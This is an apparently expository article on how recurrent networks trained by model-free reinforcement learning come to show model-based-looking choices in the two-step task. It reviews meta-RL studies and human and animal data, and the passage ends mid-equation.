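# Model-based behavior in recurrent networks trained by model-free reinforcement learning

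## Model-free learning, model-based control and the two-step task

A recurrent neural network is a computer model made of simple connected units, in which the activity at each moment depends on the current input and on the network's own activity a moment before. Researchers can train such a network by reward alone, without giving it a description of its task. The training rule adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. After training, with the weights frozen, the network can still change its choices from trial to trial. In a laboratory test called the two-step task, those choices can look like those of someone who works out in advance where each option leads. Psychologists and neuroscientists give the same test to people and animals, often with choices as their only evidence about whether the subject plans.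 A trained network is useful for judging that evidence because its builders know which rule trained it, and the rule itself does no planning.

The two-step task rests on a distinction between two ways of using reward: model-free learning and model-based control.

### Two ways of learning from reward

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, uses the term reinforcement learning for settings in which a learner receives reward signals but is not shown the right answer. The learner, which may be an animal, a person or a program, takes an action in one state and moves to another, perhaps receiving a reward. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of an action is the reward the learner can expect after taking it. In the tasks below, each trial ends with one reward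 or none, so counting a reward as 1 and no reward as 0 makes a value an estimated probability of reward.

Learning starts from the reward prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it got:

δ = r + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward, V is the value of a state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A positive δ means the outcome was better than expected. In the 1990s researchers found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern much like this error. The idea that dopamine drives learning in this way is now well established. Jensen notes that later experiments have challenged the simple version of this idea, and that some theories now connect dopamine with salience and movement as well as reward.

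Model-free learning uses the error to correct a stored value, and keeps no record of which states an action leads to. For the first choice in the two-step task, its simplest form is:

Q(chosen action) ← Q(chosen action) + α × [r − Q(chosen action)]

Q is the value of an action, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. At the next choice, the learner looks up the stored values and compares them.

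This version credits the first action directly with the final reward. Other model-free learners pass the credit back in stages. They move the action's value toward the value of the state that followed it, and use the reward to update the value of that state. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) gives the general rule, SARSA(λ), in which the parameter λ sets the mix of these two methods. The first action's value is updated using only the final reward when λ = 1, and only the value of the state that followed when λ = 0. For any λ, the rule does not use the probability that an action leads to a given state.

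Model-based control does use that probability. The learner keeps a value for each state in which reward may come, and corrects it with a prediction error:

V(state reached) ← V(state reached) + α × [r − V(state reached)]

It also holds the transition probabilities, that is, how likely each action is to lead to each state. Before every choice it combines the two. With two possible states, a and b, the calculation is:

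Q(action) = P(a | action) × V(a) + P(b | action) × V(b)

where P(a | action) is the probability of reaching state a after that action. This sum is planning in about its smallest form, since the learner works out what each available action would lead to and chooses on that basis. Prediction errors occur in both kinds of learner. What sets model-based control apart is that knowledge of the transitions enters at the moment of choice.

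*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the trade-off between the two approaches. A model-free learner looks up stored values, which is quick and takes little computation, but the values become outdated when the world changes, and the learner has to experience the consequences again to update them. A model-based learner can use one new fact to re-evaluate every action it affects, but needs more computation before each choice.

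### Outcome devaluation

Long before the two-step task, psychologists used outcome devaluation to test for flexible, or goal-directed, choice. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, define goal-directed behavior as depending on knowledge of what an action usually produces and current desire for that outcome. Devaluation changes only the desire. An experimenter trains an animal to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and a second lever for pellets of another, then makes one flavor unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers. The experimenter then returns the animal to the levers but delivers no pellets, so it cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. An animal that represents the outcome of each press should avoid the lever for the devalued flavor,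 whereas an animal relying on stored values should press both as before. Animals typically pass this test early in training and can fail it after long practice, a change that researchers have interpreted as a shift from model-based to model-free control. However, the procedure challenges the animal with a devalued outcome only once. Akam and colleagues explain the appeal of a task that keeps the logic of devaluation but yields hundreds of choices, with values that vary by degrees.

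### The original two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, built a task of this kind. Seventeen adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. Each trial began with a choice between two options, shown as Tibetan characters in colored boxes. Each option led to one second-stage state on 70 percent of trials (a common transition) and to the other on 30 percent (a rare transition). Participants then chose between two new options in the state they reached, and this second choice either won money or did not.

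The transition probabilities stayed fixed, but the reward probability of each of the four second-stage options changed by a small random amount after every trial (standard deviation 0.025), bouncing back whenever it reached 0.25 or 0.75. No option stayed best for good, so participants had a reason to keep learning. Before the scan, the experimenters told participants that the reward probabilities would change and the transition probabilities would not. They also explained that each first-stage option led mainly to one second-stage state, but did not say which option led to which state. Participants then practiced for 50 trials with a different set of images.

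Model-free and model-based learners respond differently to a reward after a rare transition. Suppose a participant picks the left-hand character, reaches the state it rarely leads to, and wins there. Simple reinforcement favors picking the left-hand character again, because that choice ended in a win. A participant who uses the transition structure should instead favor the right-hand character, because it leads to the rewarded state more often.

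Planning brings no extra reward in this design, even though the task is meant to test planning. Akam and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner over ten sessions of 10,000 trials, with settings tuned to collect as much reward as possible. The model-based learner won on 55.7 percent of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choices at both stages. Kool and colleagues tested a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice, and found no setting in which more model-based control reliably brought more reward. They point out that the task can still measure the balance between the two kinds of control. But people who have heard the rules may be willing to plan for no gain, and Akam and colleagues doubt that animals would be. When elaborate strategies bring so little extra reward, an animal may just pick the same option every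 time.

### The reduced task

For that reason Akam and colleagues analyzed a simplified version with three changes. The common transition happens on 80 percent of trials instead of 70. Each second-stage state offers a single action, so the first choice is the only decision. The reward probabilities change abruptly instead of drifting: state a is rewarded with probability 0.8 and state b with probability 0.2, and the two swap every 50 trials. In this version, tuned model-based learners received a reward on 64.9 percent of trials, compared with 59.4 percent for model-free ones.

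The block structure also gives the task a latent state, a fact that matters for choice but that the subject cannot see. Here, the latent state is which of the two second-stage states is currently more likely to give a reward. The subject gets no signal when a reversal occurs, and a single outcome is weak evidence because even the better state gives no reward on one visit in five. The subject can infer the latent state only from past outcomes and where they occurred. The original task's four drifting reward probabilities are also hidden, but they cannot be reduced to a single binary variable.

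### One trial, worked through

In this example, first-stage action A leads to state a on 80 percent of trials, and action B leads to state b on 80 percent. All values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The subject chooses A, makes a rare transition to state b, and receives a reward.

The model-free learner, in its simplest form, moves the value of A halfway from 0.5 to 1:

Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

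B keeps its value of 0.5. Since A now has the higher value, the model-free learner stays with A.

The model-based learner makes the same correction to the state where the reward arrived, so V(b) rises to 0.75 while V(a) remains at 0.5. It then computes the value of each action from the transition probabilities:

Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

Now B has the higher value, so the model-based learner switches to it. The two learners had the same experience, learning rate and size of prediction error, but ended up with opposite preferences.

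Neither learner has to choose the action it values more every time. Modelers usually turn values into choices with the softmax rule, which makes the higher-valued action more likely but not certain. With two actions, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [Q(A) − Q(B)])), where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow values. The table below applies the rule to the four things that can happen after a choice of A, with β = 5, the value Akam and colleagues used for their model-based learner. Each row starts again from values of 0.5.

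| What followed the choice of A | Model-free Q(A), Q(B) | Model-free chance of staying | Model-based Q(A), Q(B) | Model-based chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.68 |

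In the last row, the lack of reward in state b lowers the value of that state. This reduces the value of action B more than that of A, so the model-based learner becomes more likely to repeat A, even though A has just gone unrewarded.

### The stay-probability plot

An experimenter can observe a subject's choices but not the subject's values. The usual analysis therefore sorts trials into the four groups of the table and calculates, for each group, how often the subject repeated the first-stage action on the next trial. This frequency is called the stay probability, and the standard way to show behavior in the task is to plot it for all four groups.

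Under the standard reading, a model-free subject has a high stay probability after reward and a low one after non-reward, whatever the transition. For a model-based subject, reward raises the stay probability after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one. This is a transition-outcome interaction, because the effect of the outcome depends on the transition. Researchers measure it with a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no events, which predicts whether the subject stays or switches from the last trial's reward, its transition and their interaction. They treat a reward effect as the mark of model-free learning and a positive interaction as the mark of model-based control, although other strategies can produce the same stay probabilities.

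Researchers infer the calculation behind a subject's choices from the pattern of those choices. The worked trial shows only that a subject who plans in this way will produce the crossover. It does not rule out other calculations that lead to the same pattern.

### The mixture in human choices

People typically show both marks. In the experiment by Daw and colleagues, reward made participants more likely to repeat a choice overall, and the interaction was also clear. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed a positive reward effect, 10 showed a positive interaction, and 7 showed both. Participants also tended to repeat their previous choice regardless of what had happened.

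To put a number on the balance, Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model that runs both kinds of learner side by side and mixes their values:

Q(action) = w × Q_model-based(action) + (1 − w) × Q_model-free(action)

A weight w of 1 means purely model-based choice, and a weight of 0 means purely model-free choice. The median participant had a weight of 0.39, and prediction-error signals in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected a similar blend. With that weight, the mixed learner in the worked trial values A at 0.67 and B at 0.58. Its probability of choosing A again is about 0.62 after the rare reward, compared with 0.74 after a common one. A plot of these stay probabilities shows both a reward effect and an interaction, as the human data do.

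Much larger samples show the same pattern. Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, turned the task into a shooting game and analyzed 5,005 players. The regression gave a reward effect of 0.47 and an interaction of 0.27, both far from zero. The game displayed the transition probabilities as colored balls in two containers, so ignorance of those probabilities can hardly explain the model-free part. The balance shifted with the design of the task. In two matched groups of 2,138 players, the average interaction was 0.30 with 80/20 transitions and 0.22 with 70/30.

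Participants' knowledge of the task matters even more. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and their co-authors (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a version of the reduced task without telling them how it worked. During the first 300 trials, reward strongly affected the next choice, and there was no reliable interaction. By the third 300-trial session, only 10 of the 67 used model-based control, according to a comparison of fitted models. Model-based control rose sharply once the experimenters explained the structure.

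In the first session, participants pressed the second-stage key faster after common transitions than after rare ones (about 399 milliseconds versus 514), so they had learned something about which state to expect even though their choices still looked model-free. Subjects who know something about the transitions may therefore not use that knowledge when they choose.

Researchers disagree about whether the mixture comes from two kinds of learning. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that fuller instructions led people to make mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. The instructions took the form of a story, as they explain in a later essay, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* They also showed by simulation that a purely model-based learner with a mistaken model of the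 task can look like a mixture, so people's apparent model-free behavior may come from misunderstanding the task.

Castro-Rodrigues and Akam tested that possibility in their own data with three model-based learners built with false beliefs about the task, and all three fitted worse than the ordinary models. This makes the explanation less likely for uninstructed players of the reduced task, at least for those particular false beliefs. It could still hold for the original version, where participants hear the rules first and may misunderstand them in other ways. The mixture reliably describes how people choose, but its cause is less certain.

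### Recurrent networks in the same task

The learners described so far store their experience in a few explicit numbers, such as Q(A) or V(b), and update them by a fixed rule after each trial. A recurrent network has no such list, but its activity feeds back into itself, so traces of earlier choices and outcomes can persist and affect the next choice even when no weights change. An experimenter can run a trained network on the two-step task, sort its trials into the same four groups and draw the same plot, but cannot tell from the plot whether anything in the network's activity corresponds to the value of an action, a table of transitions or an estimate of the latent state.

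## How reward training builds a learning procedure into a network's activity

A recurrent network trained by reward on many related tasks can develop a learning procedure that runs in its activity and keeps working after the weights stop changing. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. The training algorithm changes the weights slowly, over thousands of tasks, while the learned procedure changes the network's activity from one trial to the next within a single task.

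Two groups reported the method in 2016. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, mainly at the AI company DeepMind, described it in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Duan, Schulman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, described it in *RL²*, which is named for the idea of using one reinforcement learning algorithm to produce another.

### One round of training

The simplest example is the two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options, or arms, that pay out with different unknown probabilities. It resembles the two-step task without the second stage. Wang and colleagues drew each arm's reward probability at random between 0 and 1, which gave them an endless family of related tasks. Training then repeated four steps:

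1. The program draws a task from the family, in this case a new pair of reward probabilities that hold for an episode of 100 trials. It also resets the network's activity, so that earlier tasks leave no trace except in the weights.
2. At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action and the reward that followed. A bandit offers nothing to observe, so here the network received the trial number instead.
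3. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come. The program picks an action according to those probabilities and pays out or not.
4. After a stretch of steps, the training algorithm makes a small change to the weights, based on the rewards in that stretch.

The reward has two separate uses here. It drives the changes to the weights, and it is also one of the network's inputs.

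Neither arm is better on average across the family of tasks, so a network that always chose the left arm would win about half of all trials. To win more often, it has to base its choices on earlier outcomes in the same episode. Weights that make this possible lead to more reward, so training moves the network toward them. Duan and colleagues make the general point that when different tasks call for different strategies, the network must act on its evidence about which task it is in.

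### The rule that changes the weights

Wang and colleagues used a training algorithm called advantage actor-critic, which they took from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The "actor" is the output that gives the action probabilities, and the "critic" is the output that estimates value. The algorithm first adds up the rewards over k steps and uses the critic's estimate for everything after that:

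R(t) = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) × r(t+k−1) + γ^k × V(t+k)

The prediction error is the difference between this return and the critic's earlier estimate:

δ(t) = R(t) − V(t)

When k = 1, δ is the reward prediction error from the previous section. Suppose instead that k = 2, γ is 0.9, and the critic's estimate is 5.0. The agent receives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and the critic's estimate is then 5.2. The two-step return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5.2 = 5.21, so δ is about 0.21.

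The same group's 2018 paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, by Wang and Kurth-Nelson with six co-authors, sets out the three terms that determine the weight change. Written as a single quantity for the algorithm to increase, they are:

J = δ × log π(action taken) − (β_v / 2) × δ² + β_e × H(π)

Here π is the set of action probabilities, and β_v and β_e set the relative importance of the second and third terms.

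The first term trains the policy. When δ is positive, the algorithm makes the chosen action more likely in similar circumstances, and when δ is negative, it makes the action less likely. The algorithm treats δ as a fixed number in this term. The second term trains the critic by penalizing the gap between its estimate and the return. In the third term, H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Mnih and colleagues found that this term improved exploration by keeping the network from settling too early on a poor fixed choice. In the bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues lowered β_e from 1 to 0 during training, which gradually removed the incentive to choose at random.

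The algorithm works out how each weight affected J by tracing influences backward through earlier steps, a technique called backpropagation through time. In the bandit task, it went back up to 100 steps. A reward on trial 30 can therefore change the weights that controlled what the network stored on trial 5.

### How the network keeps information across trials

A basic recurrent network recalculates its entire activity at every step, and must learn a very precise mapping just to copy a piece of information forward unchanged. Both of the papers by Wang and colleagues used a design that avoids this difficulty, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each of its units contains a memory cell whose content carries over to the next step by default. Three gates, with values between 0 and 1, control the cell:

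c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

The cell's content is c, and g is the new information that could be added to it. The forget gate f sets how much old content stays, the input gate i sets how much of g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the content reaches the rest of the network as h. The weights determine how the gates and g depend on the current input and the network's previous output.

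A constructed example shows how such a cell can learn while every weight stays the same. Suppose that after a choice of the left arm, f is 0.9, i is 0.1, and g is close to 1 if a reward came and 0 if it did not. After a choice of the right arm, f is 1 and i is 0. Writing r for the reward, the cell then changes after each left choice as follows:

c ← 0.9 × c + 0.1 × r = c + 0.1 × (r − c)

This is the simple model-free update from the previous section with a learning rate of 0.1, except that the value of the left arm is now stored in the network's activity. The network needs its last action as an input because, without it, the gates could not respond differently to left and right. Since the gates depend on the inputs, the learning rate could also change with circumstances. A trained network does not have to store values in this simple form, and the same equations allow many other procedures.

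Wang and Kurth-Nelson state that the effect depends on recurrence and not on any specific gating mechanism. Duan and colleagues, for example, used a related design, the gated recurrent unit.

### The frozen-weights test

Experimenters test whether a network has acquired a learning procedure by stopping the training algorithm and giving the network new tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 bandit episodes, set the training algorithm's learning rate to zero, and ran 300 more episodes. The network still improved within each episode. Wang and Kurth-Nelson show examples in which it tries both arms and gradually settles on the better one, taking longer when the reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 than when they are 0.75 and 0.25.

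The improvement in the network's choices from the first trial to the last must come from changes in its activity, which each new action and reward can alter. The weights are the same throughout, and the reset clears any activity left over from earlier episodes.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs and left the other inputs in place. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task. The training algorithm could still use rewards to adjust the weights, but the network received no information about which arm was giving rewards in the current episode.

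The idea that a network can learn with fixed weights is older than meta-RL. Wang and colleagues credit Hochreiter and colleagues, who showed in 2001 that ordinary supervised training, in which the network is shown correct answers, can produce this ability. Their recurrent network received each new problem together with the correct answer to the previous one. In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) trained networks on the sixteen logical functions of two yes-or-no inputs, such as AND and OR, changing the function every 256 examples. After training, an LSTM needed about ten examples to learn each new function, with no change to its weights.

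Younger and colleagues examined that network and found that its memory cells used a four-unit binary code to label the sixteen functions. The network seems to have identified which of a known set of functions it was facing, which is easier than learning an arbitrary function from scratch. A network trained on bandits could do something similar if its family of tasks were small enough. But it has to learn both what to remember and which arms to try, because each reward gives it information only about the arm it chose.

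### How well the learned procedure performs

Wang and colleagues measured performance by regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the better arm:

Regret = sum over trials of (reward probability of the best arm − reward probability of the chosen arm)

When two arms of a bandit give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, which is the expected reward lost by not choosing the better arm. The network was compared with three algorithms designed for bandit tasks. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has tried less often. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's value, draws a random value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the future benefit of learning more about it.

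The network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than the Gittins index. These results come from the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so a typical run may do worse. Wang and colleagues selected the five runs on one half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half.

Duan and colleagues reached similar results with a different training algorithm, trust region policy optimization. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits for three of their nine setups.

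| Arms and choices | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 100 choices | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 choices | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 choices | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the first two rows, the network slightly outscores the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues describe the index as optimal for a fixed number of trials, but Duan and colleagues say more exactly that it is optimal when the choices go on forever and later rewards count for less. They also had to approximate the index. Another method can therefore do slightly better in a short series of choices.

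The last row shows a clear shortfall. To find its cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could carry out the better procedure, but reward training had not produced it. A poor result after reward training is therefore weak evidence about what such a network can compute.

### A procedure fitted to its tasks

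The learned procedure depends on the family of tasks used in training. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always summed to 1, so a win on one arm was evidence against the other. These networks did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent, presumably because they still treated each outcome as evidence about both arms.

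Another experiment tested whether the network would give up immediate reward for information. One of ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. Each episode lasted five choices. Choosing the eleventh arm first pays 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random pick among the other ten, but it lets the player collect 5 on each of the remaining four choices, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the ten ordinary arms one by one until finding the one that pays 5 yields an average total of 11. The trained network chose the eleventh arm first, then used the information to choose the arm that paid 5.

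The training algorithm has no term that rewards gaining information. It explores only by sampling actions at random and using an entropy term to keep action probabilities spread out for a time. The trained network made one well-chosen test and then stopped exploring, because that sequence had earned the most reward over the episode.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson found a similar contrast in the speed of learning. They used a volatile bandit, in which the reward probabilities are sometimes stable and sometimes reverse often. In the stable part of a test episode, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25 for 100 trials. In the volatile part, the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 and swapped every 25 trials. Past outcomes go out of date sooner in the volatile part, so a good learner should give more weight to recent ones. Behrens and colleagues had earlier found that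 people do this.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson estimated the network's learning rate, α, by fitting the simple model-free update to runs of ten choices. The estimate rose in volatile periods and fell in stable ones, although the weights stayed frozen. About 37 percent of the network's units carried information about the current volatility.

The trained network's estimated learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the training algorithm's learning rate of 0.00005. The exact ratio means little, because the training algorithm's rate scales changes to weights, while the estimated rates scale changes to an estimate of reward. But the gap illustrates that slow training does not limit how fast the trained network can respond to a new outcome.

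A fitted learning rate is limited evidence of the mechanism behind a network's choices. In a similar task in the 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues found that a rule with a changing learning rate fitted the network's choices better than one with a fixed rate, and that allowing for occasional choices unrelated to value improved the fit further. They concluded that the network probably did not follow the simple fixed-rate rule exactly. The estimated learning rate, α, summarizes how strongly recent outcomes affected choice, and a network could produce that effect without storing a value for each arm.

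### What the training needs

Wang and colleagues name three ingredients of meta-RL: a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, a series of related tasks, and inputs that report the last action and reward. Performance fell to chance without the reward input, which supports the need for the third ingredient. As evidence for recurrence, they cite a navigation experiment by Mirowski and colleagues in which the goal moved to a new place in each episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without recurrence did not improve this way, but it also received only the current image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recurrence.

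Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested memory and task structure more directly. They used a transformer, which has no recurrent activity but can look back over a stored record of recent events. They scored it on a three-armed bandit, where 0 means random choice and 1 means always choosing the best arm. The transformer scored 0.70 when the same bandit lasted for 30 episodes on average, but only 0.04, within the margin of error of chance, when it lasted for one on average. Cutting the record from 1,024 items to 32 also brought the score down to chance. These results suggest that the network needs some form of memory for recent events, and recurrence is one way to provide it.

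Researchers now often call the wider phenomenon in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to agents that solve new tasks from their recent history without changing their weights, and traces the hypothesis of a learned algorithm back to Duan and colleagues, among others. Researchers are still studying why standard training should produce weights that make this possible, and *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses that question.

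### What "model-free" describes

Advantage actor-critic is model-free, and none of the three terms in J rewards the network for predicting where its actions lead. In *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024) therefore find it striking that networks trained this way can match behavior that researchers usually attribute to planning.

But the label describes only the training algorithm. If information about transitions helps the network earn reward, training can build that information into the weights, even though the algorithm itself doesn't represent it. The learned procedure might be model-free, model-based or something else. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) finds that the activity of transformers trained by reinforcement learning appears to carry out a standard kind of value learning from prediction errors. Wang and colleagues expected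 that training on varied but structured tasks would often yield procedures in a "grey area between model-free and model-based". Neither the training algorithm nor the frozen-weights test can show which kind of procedure a given network has learned.

The network can store in its weights whatever is the same across all its training tasks, so in each episode it has to learn through its activity only what varies between them. Duan and colleagues also trained networks on small random environments with ten states and five actions, where both the transition probabilities and the rewards differed from task to task. Over ten episodes in a new environment, their network earned more reward than any of the designed algorithms they tried (156.2, against 150.2 for the best of them), but over 100 episodes it earned less than the best one. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on the two-step task, they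 kept the transition probabilities the same in every episode and varied only which second-stage state gave more reward.

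## What trained networks did in the two-step task

Because the transition probabilities were fixed, the networks only had to discover which second-stage state gave more reward in each episode. In two experiments, published in 2016 and 2018, networks with frozen weights produced the choice pattern that researchers usually interpret as model-based control. Both research teams also gave reasons to doubt that their networks were planning.

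### The ten-trial experiment of 2016

Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 LSTM units on a small version of the task. Action A led to state a on 75 percent of trials and to state b on 25 percent, and action B did the reverse. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At the start of each ten-trial episode, the program randomly chose which state was better and kept that fixed throughout. Each trial took two steps, so an episode lasted 20 steps, and the training algorithm could trace influences back through all of them. At every step the network received the current state, its last action, the last reward and the step number.

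The better first-stage action earns a reward on 70 percent of trials (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and the worse one on 30 percent. The network starts each episode with no information about which action is better. A single reward in state a then makes it nine times as likely that a is the better state as that b is, and the absence of a reward there is equally strong evidence for b. The transition itself is not evidence about which state is better, because the transition probabilities are the same in every episode.

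The best second choice therefore depends only on which state the network reached and whether that state gave a reward. For example, the network should always switch after a rare transition followed by a reward. This pattern is the most extreme form of the transition-outcome interaction, and reward training favors it regardless of how the network produces it.

The trained network's stay-probability plot showed what Wang and colleagues call a "perfectly model-based profile". When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, as it had in the bandit tasks.

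They did not conclude that the network was planning. In their closing discussion, they cite Akam and colleagues to point out that a model-free system can make the same choices if it has a suitable representation of its current state, and they write that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

An ordinary model-free learner in this task treats the start of every trial as the same state, so it stores a single value for action A. If its internal state also includes what happened on the previous trial, it can store one value for A after a reward in state a and another for A after a reward in state b. Ordinary prediction errors will make the first value high and the second low. When choosing, the learner looks up a stored value and does not work out where A leads, yet it switches actions after a rare transition leads to a reward, as a planner would.

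This suspicion is reasonable because training contained only two kinds of episode, one in which state a was better and one in which b was. A network can do well by identifying the kind of episode and following a habit suited to it, much as the network of Younger and colleagues seems to have identified which logical function it was given. Wang and colleagues thought that more varied training could produce more explicitly model-based control, and they pointed to earlier work with recurrent networks trained on random mazes.

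### The longer version of 2018

Wang and Kurth-Nelson returned to the task as part of a theory that meta-RL also takes place in the brain. They propose that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it, which they treat as one recurrent network. If they are right, model-based control in the prefrontal cortex could result from model-free training by dopamine. One prediction is that interfering with brief dopamine signals during initial training should prevent or weaken model-based control.

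The network again had 48 LSTM units, but the task was harder to track. The common transition happened on 80 percent of trials. The two states still gave reward with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but these probabilities had a 2.5 percent chance of swapping at the start of every trial. A 100-trial episode therefore contained an average of 2.5 reversals, and the network received no signal when one happened. The network trained for 10,000 episodes, or a million trials, and was then tested on 300 more episodes with its weights frozen. Eight runs of the simulation differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the chance events of training.

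The stay-probability plot for the eight networks had the same form as the one for the 2016 network. Wang and Kurth-Nelson showed it beside data from rats that had performed almost the same task, and the two patterns looked alike.

Networks behaved comparably when they received the reward prediction error as input instead of the reward. This suggests that a network does not need the reward as an input, as long as some signal indicates how the last trial turned out.

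### The influence of earlier trials

The stay-probability plot relates each choice to one earlier trial, but the best choice in this version of the task depends on more than one. An observer who knows the rules can track the probability that state a is the better one. After a long series of outcomes that favor a, this probability levels off at about 0.97 because a reversal is always possible. One contrary outcome lowers it to about 0.78, so the observer should still choose A. A second contrary outcome in a row lowers it to about 0.29, so the observer should switch.

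A lagged regression, which predicts the current choice from the transitions and outcomes of several earlier trials, can detect this kind of dependence. Wang and Kurth-Nelson used the previous five trials and estimated a separate weight for each of the four combinations of transition and outcome at each lag. The pattern of weights resembled the one in the rats.

In a figure caption, they write that the pattern in the rats "rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism". The paper's supplement makes clear that this refers to the reward-as-cue strategy, not to every model-free explanation. The strategy is a fixed rule that bases the next choice on the place and outcome of the last trial. It ignores what happened three or four trials ago, so it does not fit a regression in which earlier trials matter.

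Wang and Kurth-Nelson had two other reasons to reject reward-as-cue for their network. The strategy earned less reward in simulation than the network did, and it fitted the network's choices significantly worse than the alternatives did.

According to the supplement, the network may have used latent-state inference, which tracks the probability that each state is the better one and maps that estimate to an action. Latent-state inference earned about as much reward as the network and a model-based learner, and it fitted the network's choices about as well as the model-based learner did. The small difference in fit disappeared when the model-based learner was also told that one state yields high reward exactly when the other yields low reward.

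Whether latent-state inference counts as model-based depends partly on the definition. It requires some model of the task, because the learner must know how likely a reward is in each latent state. Wang and Kurth-Nelson consider this a weaker sense of the term than looking ahead through a model of the transitions. They designed a separate task to test for looking ahead, because the two-step task could not show whether the networks did so.

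### The match in prediction errors

The critic's estimates can be used to calculate a prediction error at every step, even when the weights no longer change. Daw and colleagues had found that activity in the human striatum partly followed model-based prediction errors, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson asked whether their network's errors would too.

Two reference algorithms processed the same sequence of trials as the network, and each produced a series of prediction errors to compare with the network's. The model-free algorithm was SARSA(0), which passes credit back one stage at a time. The model-based algorithm was a planner that calculated the value of each first action from the transition probabilities.

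The two reference series overlap, partly because both algorithms respond to the same rewards. Wang and Kurth-Nelson therefore compared them with the network in two stages:

1. They used the model-based errors alone to predict the network's errors. The r² was 0.89, which means that the model-based errors accounted for 89 percent of the variation.
2. They removed from the model-free errors everything that the model-based errors could predict, and checked whether the remainder was related to the network's errors. The r² was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is effectively zero.

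Consistent with this, only the model-based errors contributed significantly when a further regression included both series together. The main comparison used 30 episodes from one of the eight trained networks. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report that other runs gave very similar results in analyses of this kind.

The comparison is good evidence against SARSA(0) as a description of the network, but much weaker evidence for planning. The reference planner did not learn the value of each second-stage state by ordinary trial and error, as the one used by Daw and colleagues did. It tracked the latent state instead. After each outcome it used the true rules of the task to update p, the probability that state a was the better one. Its expected reward in the two states was:

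V(a) = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

V(b) = 0.1 × p + 0.9 × (1 − p)

The planner then combined these values with the transition probabilities:

Q(A) = 0.8 × V(a) + 0.2 × V(b)

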